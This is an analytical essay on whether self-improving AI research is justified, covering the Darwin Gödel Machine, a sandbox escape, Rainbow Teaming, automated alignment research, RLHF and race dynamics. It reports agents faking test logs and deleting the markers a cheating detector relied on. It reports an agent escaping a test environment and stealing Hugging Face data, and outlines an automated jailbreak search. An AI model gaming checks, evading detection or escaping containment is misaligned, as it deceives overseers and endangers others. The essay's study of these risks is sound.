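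A loop that cannot sustain itself can still speed up research. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of the company's pace. Within two months, METR estimated a nearly twofold acceleration and Anthropic issued its own notice to investors, so a reassurance based on the September finding would soon have needed revising.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers what would happen if AI did all of the research. It concludes that software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. In its model, this means full automation would overcome diminishing returns, and AI could become dramatically more advanced within months on the same hardware. A fixed supply of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training a new model can take months, but Forethought thinks more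 efficient algorithms could ease both constraints. These conclusions are compatible with the finding by Cunningham and colleagues, because people still do much of the research today.

Lambert doubts that full automation is near. He says machine-learning research is messy work that depends on looking through data, building intuitions and betting on hunches, whereas AI systems are good at improving a narrow measure by rapid trial and error. A commenter on his article replied that the forecasts he criticises assume systems that also beat people at the messy parts. That is a fair reply, but the forecasters still have to show that such systems will exist.

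Small tests so far favour Lambert. METR let six models each spend up to 10,000 dollars on improving a program for training a small language model. People had already optimised the program heavily, and The Decoder reports that the models made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples, since several observers had noticed that agents take only the low-hanging fruit. If agents remain unable to make the harder improvements, gains from automated research will taper off. More capable agents would change that, but the tests don't show whether they will be developed.

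### The missing judge

Zitong Yang argues that the self-improvement loop itself is weak because people still choose what an AI should improve and AI judges its own results poorly. He told Schlak that a truly self-improving system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence, and would then divide that goal into smaller tasks by itself. He considers the second problem, verification, the real gap.

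The need for human goals limits the system's autonomy but not how capable the resulting model can be. People could choose every target, leave the rest to AI and still end up with a dangerous model. The division of labour may also be shifting. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. However, Anthropic was assessing its own product, and making one good decision is easier than planning a research programme.

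Verification is the more serious obstacle, but how much it matters depends on the task. A computer can check whether a program runs faster without understanding the program, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a research direction is promising or a model is honest. Self-improvement may therefore advance quickly on speed and coding while stalling elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues also expect narrow capabilities to accelerate before broad ones.

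An automatic score can replace the missing judge and keep the loop running, but the loop will also continue when the score is wrong. A system that cannot tell good changes from bad ones may be too weak to reach superintelligence and still produce many generations of changes that nobody wanted. Yang presents verification as a problem that researchers are trying to solve, although he is unsure whether they will. Until someone gives a reason why they cannot, his argument is closer to a forecast than to a proof that the method is weak.

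### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-documented example of such a loop comes from Clune's laboratory and the company Sakana AI. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) builds on Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so the paper replaces proof with testing.

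They began with one simple coding agent, a program that uses a language model to solve programming tasks. It had a tool for running commands and another for editing files. The system then repeated the following steps 80 times:

1. Pick an agent from an archive, with a preference for agents that score well and have produced few descendants.
2. Have that agent read the logs of its own test runs, propose a new feature and write it into its own code.
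3. Test the new agent, first on 10 tasks and then on more if it does well.
4. Add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

Keeping weaker agents was useful because the final best agent descended from two versions that had scored lower than their parents. The system gave itself finer editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a task, using a second model to pick the best one. When the researchers froze the agent that made the changes, so that it improved other agents but not itself, progress soon tapered off, which is some evidence that the improvements compound, though on a very small scale.

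| Benchmark and language model | First agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

Both benchmarks consist of programming tasks. The last two rows show how the finished agent performed with language models that the search had not used.

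The paper's safety section gives reasons to think the experiment was harmless. The agents ran under strict time limits in sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what a program can reach. They could change only their own Python code, not the language model. People monitored the changes, and the archive recorded where each one came from. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful or malicious behaviour. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and the best agent fell short of the best commercial ones. The argument that the method is too weak to be dangerous is convincing for what this program could have done in 2025.

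Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* does, however, report cheating, which is a small-scale example of Yang's verification problem. Agents wrote fake logs in which their code passed tests that they had never run. The logs then became part of the agents' own input, so the agents later treated the untested changes as sound.

The researchers ran a separate experiment to see whether the system could stop itself from inventing tool results. They inserted special markers whenever an agent really used a tool, so that they could detect an agent copying the markers into ordinary text. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 with a partial but genuine solution. Another scored 2 after only two changes, by removing the markers that the detector relied on, despite instructions to leave them alone. The researchers had hidden the detection code from the agents, and they found that this kind of cheating was more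 common when the code was visible.

The agent didn't need great intelligence or bad intentions to do this. The search kept whatever scored well, and disabling the detector scored better than fixing the fault. People caught the cheat by reading the change. A larger project with thousands of changes a day would have to rely more on automatic checks like the one the agent defeated.

Zhang and colleagues did not let the agents alter the procedure that chose parents and kept the archive. They give a lack of computing power, not safety, as the reason. Some of the same researchers have since removed this restriction. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that later systems such as Hyperagents made the improvement procedure editable and performed better in several domains. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses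 agents partly by how productive their descendants are. An estimate of p therefore has to include later systems built on the same idea, even though they do not make the 2025 experiment dangerous in hindsight.

### How long a sandbox holds

Defenders of small experiments argue in part that containment would work even if the system misbehaved. But in July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped a protected test environment, got onto the internet, broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems and stole data. Nobody discovered this for several days, according to Schlak.

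The agent was not a descendant of the Darwin Gödel Machine, and the models behind it were far more capable than those of 2025, so the incident is no evidence that Zhang and colleagues took a reckless risk. It does show that a sandbox is not a permanent safeguard, because how well it contains a system depends on how capable that system is. Running the same code in the same sandbox with a newer language model therefore changes the experiment.

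The delay also matters. Zhang and colleagues rely on being able to trace every change afterwards, which helps explain what went wrong, but if an agent can reach other people's computers, finding out several days later may be too late. OpenAI, with a large staff and a strong interest in avoiding such an embarrassment, was better equipped to notice than most university laboratories.

### Theory without direct consequences

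Researchers whose work is theoretical can claim that it has no direct consequences. In 2020 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS required authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, including possible harms, and some answered that their work was too theoretical for the question to apply. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) analysed a sample of these statements, and *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2022) covered them more widely.

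Before that requirement, authors seldom discussed potential harm. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) examined 100 highly cited papers from the NeurIPS and ICML conferences. Only 15 per cent connected the project to a need in society, and 1 per cent discussed its negative potential. The papers date from 2008 to 2019, so they are evidence about past habits, and leaving harm out of a paper does not prove that the researchers never thought about it.

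More recent papers on self-improvement can be much more forthcoming about risk. *Darwin Gödel Machine* includes an ethics statement that covers misuse, unsafe changes and the limits of benchmarks, and advises against using the system without a sandbox. But it also states, without estimating either, that the benefits outweigh the risks, and a reader who ignores the advice can still download the code.

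The Gödel machine is a good test of the claim about theory. Schmidhuber proposed it more than 20 years ago, and for most of that time nobody could build anything like it. A reviewer who called it harmless would have been right about its direct effects. But once language models could write code, Zhang and colleagues took the aim and name of their own system from it.

They left out the proof. In the original design, the machine could change itself only after proving that the change was beneficial by its own measure of success. That requirement made the idea impractical, but it was also the closest thing to a safeguard. Someone assessing a theoretical method should therefore ask which of its conditions engineers are likely to drop when they try to make it work.

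Most theoretical papers never lead to a working system, and when they do, any one researcher's contribution may be tiny. It is often reasonable to describe a paper as having "no direct consequences". This becomes a poor reason for pursuing the work only when the author takes it to mean that there will be no consequences at all.

### A weak method with a stronger model

Language models make it harder to defend nearly every claim that a method is weak, because researchers can keep the method and swap the model. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0 per cent on SWE-bench with the original simple agent, slightly worse than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the agent that the search had produced, it scored 59.5 per cent, nearly 10 points better than the older model. Anyone who had tried only the simple agent would have concluded that the new model made no difference.

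With o3-mini, the same agent gained only 10 points. The gain from a method therefore depends on the model it is used with, so a test of one combination is weak evidence about another.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that as language models improve, simpler agents do well on current coding benchmarks, which could make some of the components around the model unnecessary. If so, the Darwin Gödel Machine might contribute little to later systems because companies would not need it. The researchers expect other components, such as external memory, to remain useful for harder tasks.

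A researcher who wants to rely on a method's weakness could repeat the safety assessment with each new model, or name a limit that does not depend on the model, such as a shortage of chips. A result such as solving only half of the tasks does depend on the model.

### Promising to funders, negligible to critics

Researchers sometimes describe a method as highly promising when they apply for funding and as too weak to matter when someone asks about safety. These descriptions contradict each other if they refer to the same version, period and ability. For example, a researcher would be inconsistent to tell an investor that a system will automate AI research within five years and tell a critic that neither it nor its successors ever could.

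Often, though, the descriptions concern different things. A method for teaching robots to walk can be valuable without bringing anyone closer to self-improving AI. An experiment can also be safe while its successors are not. Zhang and colleagues are "confident the work we have done was never unsafe", but add that scaled-up versions could be unsafe. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* likewise describes the same technology as having enormous potential benefits and carrying a greater risk of losing control.

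Claims about probability need the same care. An investor may be happy to back a project with a 10 per cent chance of success, since most start-ups fail and the successful ones pay for the rest. The researchers can honestly say that the project will probably fail. But if success would mean a system that could cause a catastrophe, a safety critic will consider a 10 per cent chance very large. Investors and safety critics can both use Clune's forecast for self-improving AI, and he does not tell either group that the risk is negligible.

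*Darwin Gödel Machine* attributes its experiment's safety partly to the limitations of current language models, and its conclusion describes future work that would remove some of them. Sakana AI writes that future work will scale up the approach and even let it improve the training of the language models at its core. These statements are consistent, but while the system's weakness was a good reason to run the 2025 experiment, it cannot justify running one designed to overcome that weakness.

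## The work makes AI safer

A researcher can accept that a method may become powerful and still argue that working on it makes AI safer overall. In the formula, this is a claim about S, the danger that the work removes. Companies make this claim too. Conitzer quotes a start-up whose website promises "safe, self-improving superintelligence". The claim can mean that the method finds flaws in other AI systems, that it is a safer way to build powerful AI than the alternatives, or that safety researchers need powerful models to work with.

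The same work may make AI both safer and more capable, so the test of this argument is whether the work improves safety more than capability. In the earlier example, suppose a method cuts q, the chance that safeguards are not ready, from 0.5 to 0.45. The whole field's expected loss falls from 100 to 90. But if the method also raises p, the chance that the technology becomes powerful enough to do severe harm, from 0.2 to 0.225, the loss is 1,000 × 0.225 × 0.45, or about 101, which is slightly worse than before the work was done. A 10 per cent cut in q can offset a rise in p of at most about 11 per cent.

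### Searching for flaws

Clune's essay cites two tools that use open-ended search to find weaknesses in AI models. For one of them, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, looked for adversarial prompts, which are requests worded so that a model gives a harmful answer it should refuse to give. Their search fills a grid. One side lists ten kinds of harm, such as fraud, and the other lists ten styles of attack, such as role play. Each of the 100 cells holds the best prompt so far for that combination. The search repeats these steps:

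1. Pick a prompt from the grid and a different cell to aim for, with a preference for cells whose prompts work badly.
2. Have a language model rewrite the prompt to suit the new cell, and discard the result if it is too similar to the original.
3. Send the new prompt to the target model.
4. Have another language model compare the answer with the one that the cell's current prompt produces, and keep the prompt with the more harmful answer.

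A trick that works for one kind of harm may need only small changes to work for another. Samvelyan and colleagues' search did worse when they stopped it from reusing prompts across cells.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92 per cent of the prompts worked against two of Meta's Llama models, and 98 per cent worked against two other small models. The researchers used GPT-4 to classify answers as harmful or not, and its labels matched people's about as often as people's matched each other's. They then trained one of the Llama models to refuse 1,200 of the prompts and tested it on 300 others. The success rate fell from 92 per cent to 0.3 per cent, while the model's scores in maths and general knowledge fell by less than one percentage point. The work passes the test easily, since it made the model much safer without making it more capable.

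However, when the researchers ran the whole search again on the repaired model, 39 per cent of the new prompts worked. This is the better estimate of how the model would fare against an attacker who adapts. Attackers can also reuse the prompts, which kept on average half their success rate when the researchers tried them on other models.

The other tool looks for anything surprising that a model can or cannot do. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had one model, the "scientist", invent tasks and write the code to mark them, while a second model, or the same one, tried to solve them. The scientist also discarded tasks too similar to earlier ones. With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at about ten cents each. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues, but it failed to change "dog" to "cat" in a sentence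 when it also had to reverse the words and capitalise them.

Survey participants judged 92 per cent of the tasks clear and valid, and they mostly agreed with the automatic marking. They agreed less on the hardest tasks, which is a drawback for a tool meant for increasingly capable models. The results also depended on which model acted as the scientist. With Claude Sonnet 3.5 in that role, the search found 2,873 new tasks for GPT-4o, many of them more abstract. A report that lists no dangerous abilities is therefore weak evidence that there are none. Lu and colleagues recommend the tool as an addition to existing safety tests.

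Many of the failures they describe are ordinary incompetence, and fixing those makes the model more capable. Lu and colleagues point out that models could train on the tasks, "potentially driving self-improvement in the future". Samvelyan and colleagues also present their method as a possible route to self-improvement. Whether such a search passes the test depends on what developers do with the results.

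Ordinary language models ran both searches, so neither experiment needed a self-improving AI. The two papers are good evidence that open-ended search can help with safety, but much weaker evidence for Clune's further claim that recursive self-improvement can help too.

### Improving AI together with people

Some researchers agree that self-improving AI is dangerous and propose an alternative. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, call autonomous self-improvement "fraught with danger" and argue for co-improvement, in which people and AI systems do AI research together. Developers would write benchmarks for the skills of a good research partner, such as choosing a problem, designing an experiment and analysing errors. They would then train models on those skills, as they already do for coding. People would take part in every round of research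 and learn from it too.

Weston and Foerster, who wrote the paper at Meta, claim that this would be faster and safer than leaving AI to improve by itself. For speed, they point to past breakthroughs such as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and AlexNet, the neural network that learned from it. These took researchers a lot of effort and many dead ends, and a capable AI partner might have shortened the search. This is plausible but doesn't show that a team of humans and AI would beat an AI working alone once the AI was good enough. For safety, they argue that people who take part in every round have more chances to steer, whereas an autonomous system might pursue a badly specified goal. They offer no experiments to support either claim.

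Weston and Foerster also expect success to produce a superintelligence that can improve itself, just as the approach they reject would. The extra safety therefore has to come from what people do during its development. Yet they expect AI to outpace people in more and more respects, so people would have less to contribute as mistakes became more serious. Once researchers became the slowest part of the process, a company would have a reason to remove them from it. Weston and Foerster want people always to remain a necessary part of decisions, but they propose nothing that would stop a company from removing them.

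Their two claims are also in tension. If co-improvement is faster, it leaves less time to build safeguards, so each round has to add enough safety to make up for the lost time. Nobody has measured whether it would. Foerster has worked on both approaches. He co-wrote *Rainbow Teaming* and *The AI Scientist*, the latter describing one of the fully automated research systems that they contrast with their proposal.

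### Using powerful models for safety research

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) puts the laboratories' argument as a question: can frontier models, which already help to develop their successors, also speed up alignment research enough for it to keep pace? People will also need ways to supervise systems smarter than themselves, a problem that researchers call scalable oversight. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, expects most of the effective safety work to come when researchers have systems close to being dangerous, because those systems can fail in the ways that matter. An employee who stays at a laboratory to reduce its risks can likewise argue that the job gives access to such systems.

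In March 2026, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme introduced an agent that retrains models to reduce faults such as political bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) reported that the agent beat simpler methods. In August, a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten failures, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy.

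For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and applied it to a small open model, with about 30 minutes on one chip for each attempt. It could see its own scores and those of the other agents, and then it tried again. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

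gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

If a perfect score is 1, a model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks by taking their geometric mean, which rewards methods that improve all of them. They also hid one benchmark from the agents. A monitor read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model.

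For each of the ten failures, the top method also improved the score on the hidden benchmark. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 attempts. Most of these attempts retested the same model to get a higher score by chance, and none produced a method that the paper reports.

The comparison with people needs more caution. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception and the people closed 20 per cent. But the agents had two days in which they could revise their ideas after seeing results, which the people could not do. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so some of it is luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The experiment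 shows that the agents can try many more ideas at low cost, about 4 dollars an hour against the 150 that the people received, but not that they are better researchers.

In the same study, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, which counts against the claim that human guidance speeds up progress, at least for work that can be scored with a benchmark. But the study doesn't test the co-improvement that Weston and Foerster propose, because a single idea at the start is much less than a continuing collaboration.

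The study rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but the check was fairly loose. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them, though each drop was within the margin of error. If anything, the models became safer and slightly less capable, which is a good result on the test, but users might not want the loss in capability.

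Chen and colleagues also tried having a weaker model align a stronger one, which is closer to what a laboratory would need. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data that brought an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to an alignment score of 65 per cent. The released version, with all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72 per cent. The early version had already received some of that training.

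All of this requires a test for the failure in question. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic admits that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Agents that improve test scores would not have fixed a problem that the tests missed. Chen and colleagues also warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because some failures may appear only after days of work, while feedback on capability is easier to get. In that case, the same kind of automated research could widen the gap between capability and alignment instead of closing it.

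The August study is still the best evidence here that access to powerful models helps safety research. It supports using existing models, but it doesn't show that a laboratory has to build a more powerful one before it can do useful safety work. Claude Opus 4.8 would have been just as useful to these researchers if Anthropic had built nothing more powerful afterwards.

### The dispute over human feedback

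Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is an older safety project, so people can look back at what it led to. Typically, people choose the better of two answers from a model, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training then moves the first model towards answers that the second rates highly.

Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 and defended that work in 2023. He argued that researchers have to try basic solutions before they can make progress on harder alignment problems. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use many of the same parts as RLHF. Building RLHF also gave researchers practical experience and would show them where it failed.

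He did not think RLHF had sped up AI much. In his view, training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and other people would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. Holding the method back would also have had a downside, because people would have kept underestimating AI and then faced a more sudden change.

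A critic replied that ChatGPT had just become a huge success and that RLHF was almost the only difference between it and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as an extra $10 billion of investment, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano attributed its success mainly to the chat format, easy access and a public that had not noticed how good the models already were.

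Once they compared numbers, they disagreed less than it had seemed. The critic was counting all investment in AI, which he estimated at 200 to 500 billion dollars for 2023. Ten billion is 2 to 5 per cent of that, and Christiano said he could probably accept an effect of that size. Christiano thought the release of ChatGPT had brought human-level AI forward by one to four weeks, while the critic thought 8 to 16 weeks. They still disagreed about how much of this to blame on RLHF.

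Another commenter objected that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had done no good either. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, and in a different way, matters. That is a fair answer, but if he takes credit for bringing the safety research forward, he also has to count the harm of bringing the product forward.

RLHF has since become a standard part of training chatbots, and Weston and Foerster list it among the advances that led to major shifts in AI. This supports the critic's view that RLHF improved capabilities as well as safety. But Christiano had expected it to become more important, and we would also expect wide adoption if other companies were going to develop it anyway.

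RLHF has turned out to be a useful safety measure, but one that is easy to get around. Meta had used it, with data on harmful requests, to train the Llama 2 model that Rainbow Teaming broke with 92 per cent of its prompts. Christiano hoped that later safety work would build on RLHF, and some of it has. In the August study, 95 per cent of the agents' methods against power seeking trained the model on preferences between answers. The dispute depends mostly on how much later all this would have happened without him, which remains unknown.

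### Separating safety from capability

Much of the argument over RLHF arises because people like capable assistants, so a model that pleases them more may simply be more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for the same problem across AI safety benchmarks. The title is their term for presenting progress in capability as progress in safety.

Ren and colleagues began with the scores of 26 chat models on ordinary capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as maths, medicine and common sense. Using a statistical technique called principal component analysis, they found the weighted combination of these scores that varied most between models. It accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. For each safety benchmark, they then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on that benchmark and their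 ranking by capability. A correlation of 100 per cent means that the rankings are identical, zero means that they are unrelated, and a negative figure means that more capable models tend to be less safe.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
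| Discrim-Eval | Bias in decisions about people | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to get harmful answers | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. Three of the safety benchmarks in the table are above that, so a company could raise its scores on them just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capability.

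The choice of measure can matter more than the choice of research subject. A well-calibrated model is right about 70 per cent of the time when its stated confidence is 70 per cent. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 95.5 per cent with the accuracy of language models because it also rewards correct answers. A measure that isolates calibration had a correlation of only 20.1 per cent.

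Resistance to adversarial prompts did not rise with capability, so Rainbow Teaming worked on a problem that scaling alone was not solving. MT-Bench, which measures roughly what RLHF trains for, looks much like another capability benchmark. The sycophancy result also counts against the expectation that more capable models will be safer. Models without chat training showed almost the same trend, so it does not seem to be explained only by RLHF, in which people may reward agreement.

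A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability. More capable models repeat fewer misconceptions, which benefits users. Ren and colleagues argue that safety researchers should work on other problems because ordinary progress will probably solve this one. A correlation across models also does not show that a particular technique works only by raising capability. Researchers can test this by applying the technique to one model and measuring safety and capability before and after, as Samvelyan and colleagues and Chen and colleagues did. Ren and colleagues accept this reasoning but doubt that such controls are enough, because researchers have often dropped them in later work.

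The figures also come from models available in 2024, and the correlations can change. ANLI, a benchmark of trick questions, may once have measured something distinct from capability, but by 2024 its correlation with capability had reached 81.5 per cent. The analysis leaves out areas without established benchmarks, such as making a model's workings transparent and finding hidden triggers. It also measures only the models themselves. A benchmark could measure whether RLHF made a chatbot more helpful, but not how much companies then spent on building the next one, which was what Christiano and his critic were arguing about.

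## Someone else will build it anyway

Part of Christiano's defence of RLHF was that other people would have developed it once it mattered commercially. Geoffrey Hinton has said much the same about his own research. Researchers who accept that the danger is real, including Clune, often argue this way, because they can do so while believing that the danger is close and the method powerful.

### Clune's three reasons

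Clune starts his essay on self-improving AI with the benefits. He writes about people whose children are dying of leukaemia or whose parents have Alzheimer's disease, and argues that superintelligence could cure all diseases, give everyone an almost free personal education and meet human needs without ruining ecosystems. He expects massive disruption on the way but thinks the good will likely outweigh the harm.

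His second reason is that humanity will inevitably make self-improving AI, so the best thing he can do is help make it safe. He wants "the best and brightest minds" involved, especially people who care about safety, and says he respects those who would rather not work on it. Finally, he argues that open-ended search and recursive self-improvement can themselves make AI development safer by finding flaws in other models.

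Clune has also publicly sided with the critics. He co-wrote a 2024 paper in *Science* that called on humanity to prioritise AI safety, and he has advised government bodies in the United States, Canada and Europe on the risks. He has nevertheless gone ahead with the work at a company he co-founded, which has raised more than 650 million dollars.

The first two reasons fit together less well than they seem to. If self-improving AI is coming whatever Clune does, he can take credit only for the difference he makes, such as an earlier cure or a safer system. But if the benefits outweigh the risks, he has a reason to build the technology even if nobody else would.

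Asking whether a researcher would support a ban that bound everyone is one way to tell which belief matters more. Someone who does the work only because others will should say yes. Clune does not discuss such a ban, but his first reason suggests he would oppose it.

### When, how and by whom

Even if self-improving AI is certain to exist one day, a single researcher may still affect when it arrives, how safe it is and who controls it.

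The formula from the first section can estimate the harm of bringing the technology forward. This example keeps L at 1,000 and p at 0.2, and assumes that q, the chance that safeguards are not ready, falls by five percentage points for each extra year before the technology arrives. Bringing the technology forward by a year adds 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 10 to the expected loss. A researcher whose work has a benefit of 0.5 can bring it forward by a twentieth of a year, about 18 days, before the harm exceeds the benefit. Few researchers could tell whether their work exceeded that limit, since even Christiano and his critic differed by weeks over the effect of ChatGPT. The calculation also assumes that people would have used the extra time to build safeguards.

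An employee can more plausibly claim to be replaceable than a founder can. If a careful engineer turns down a job at a frontier laboratory, the laboratory will probably hire someone else, who may care less about safety. It is much less clear that anyone would have started a similar company in Clune's place. A new company also adds a competitor, which gives the existing ones another reason to hurry.

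The strength of this argument also depends on the kind of work. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains that he was joining the company to help design the character of its model, Claude. If he had refused, a less worried person might have done it instead. Someone who trains larger models can say that many others could do the same job, but then they have little reason to think that their presence makes the models safer. A person is unlikely to be easy to replace in speeding up a technology but hard to replace in making it safe. This is possible if safety skills are much scarcer than the others, but a world expert on self-improving systems probably doesn't fit that description.

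In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a case for building AI carefully. He argues that not building it would deprive people of its benefits or simply leave it to authoritarian powers. In a follow-up that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the idea that AI is a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the chance depends on how developers train their models, how well they can see what is happening inside them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong.

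Amodei calls his strategy a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety methods that others can adopt, and it competes for staff by having better practices. When a candidate accepts a job because of one of those practices, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so.

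Amodei admits that, although this strategy works best for the company in the lead, being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is encouraging its rivals to race to superintelligence as well as to better practices. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can raise standards from second place.

The disagreement depends on whether a careful laboratory that joins the race lowers the risk of catastrophe more than the added competition raises it. Suppose a careless laboratory working alone has a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careful one has a 10 per cent chance. If the careful laboratory joins the race and each is equally likely to finish first, the overall chance falls from 30 to 20 per cent. But competition may lead both to cut corners. If that adds more than ten percentage points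 to the risk from each, the careful laboratory has raised the overall risk by joining. Amodei's evidence that good practices spread is mostly his own experience of recruiting, and nobody has measured how much haste Anthropic's presence has added.

Other critics reject the premise. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because technologies develop according to what is profitable, and regulation changes what is profitable. "Someone else" may also be a small group. Alberto thinks, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, that other companies will find it hard to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, an employee of either company who says that someone else will build it mostly means one rival, at least for now, and two companies can reach an agreement more easily than fifty can.

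### When racing is the best reply

A simple example shows when a laboratory should race if it expects its rival to do so. Laboratories A and B each decide whether to race or stop, and the numbers are again illustrative:

- Finishing first is worth 10. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so the prize is worth 5 to each on average.
- A catastrophe costs each laboratory 20, whoever causes it. Its chance is 40 per cent if both race, 30 per cent if only one does, and zero if both stop.
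- If both stop, they wait for better safeguards, which is worth 2 to each.

If both race, for instance, each gets 5 − 0.4 × 20 = −3. The table gives A's result first and B's second.

| | B races | B stops |
|---|---|---|
| **A races** | −3, −3 | 4, −6 |
| **A stops** | −6, 4 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing, whatever B does. If B races, A gets −3 by racing and −6 by stopping. If B stops, A gets 4 by racing and 2 by stopping. B is in the same position, so both race and get −3, although both would prefer to stop together and get 2. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

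A's best reply depends on what it believes about the danger and the prize:

| A's changed belief | If B races, A should | If B stops, A should |
|---|---|---|
| None | race (−3 against −6) | race (4 against 2) |
| A catastrophe costs 30 | race (−7 against −9) | stop (2 against 1) |
| A catastrophe costs 60 | stop (−18 against −19) | stop (2 against −8) |
| Winning is worth 3 | stop (−6 against −6.5) | stop (2 against −3) |
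| Stopping together is worth 5 | race (−3 against −6) | stop (5 against 4) |
| The risk is 60 per cent if both race | stop (−6 against −7) | race (4 against 2) |

When a catastrophe counts as a loss of 30, A wants to stop if it can trust B to stop too, so promises and inspections become useful. They wouldn't help in the original example, where A would race even if it knew B had stopped. People who think the problem is a lack of trust are therefore assuming that the labs already fear a catastrophe enough to prefer stopping together to winning alone.

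A high overall risk is not enough to justify one laboratory stopping alone. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 50 per cent with one laboratory racing and 60 per cent with two. If B races, A still gets −7 by racing and −10 by stopping. A's choice depends on how much of the danger would disappear if it stopped. Researchers who say that someone else will build it anyway are claiming that their stopping would remove almost none of the danger.

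The prize for winning the race matters too, though researchers seldom mention it when they defend their work. Someone who cares only about preventing a catastrophe would ignore the prize, and should stop whenever a second competitor adds any risk at all. To justify joining the race, they would have to show that their laboratory makes it safer, not just that it will happen without them.

A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute analyses a similar race between two players. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, the outcome depends on the gap in capability between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and uncertainty about whether there is a prize. Depending on the conditions, both may pause, both may race, both may want to pause but not trust each other, or the leader may pause while the laggard races to catch up.

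People who oppose stopping alone usually fear that a trailing rival will sprint to catch up. In the model, the sprint ends when the rival comes to see a catastrophe as worse than it did before, and cutting the rival's supply of chips does not have the same effect. The New Indian Express criticises Amodei's September essay on this point, because he gives three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident information with Beijing.

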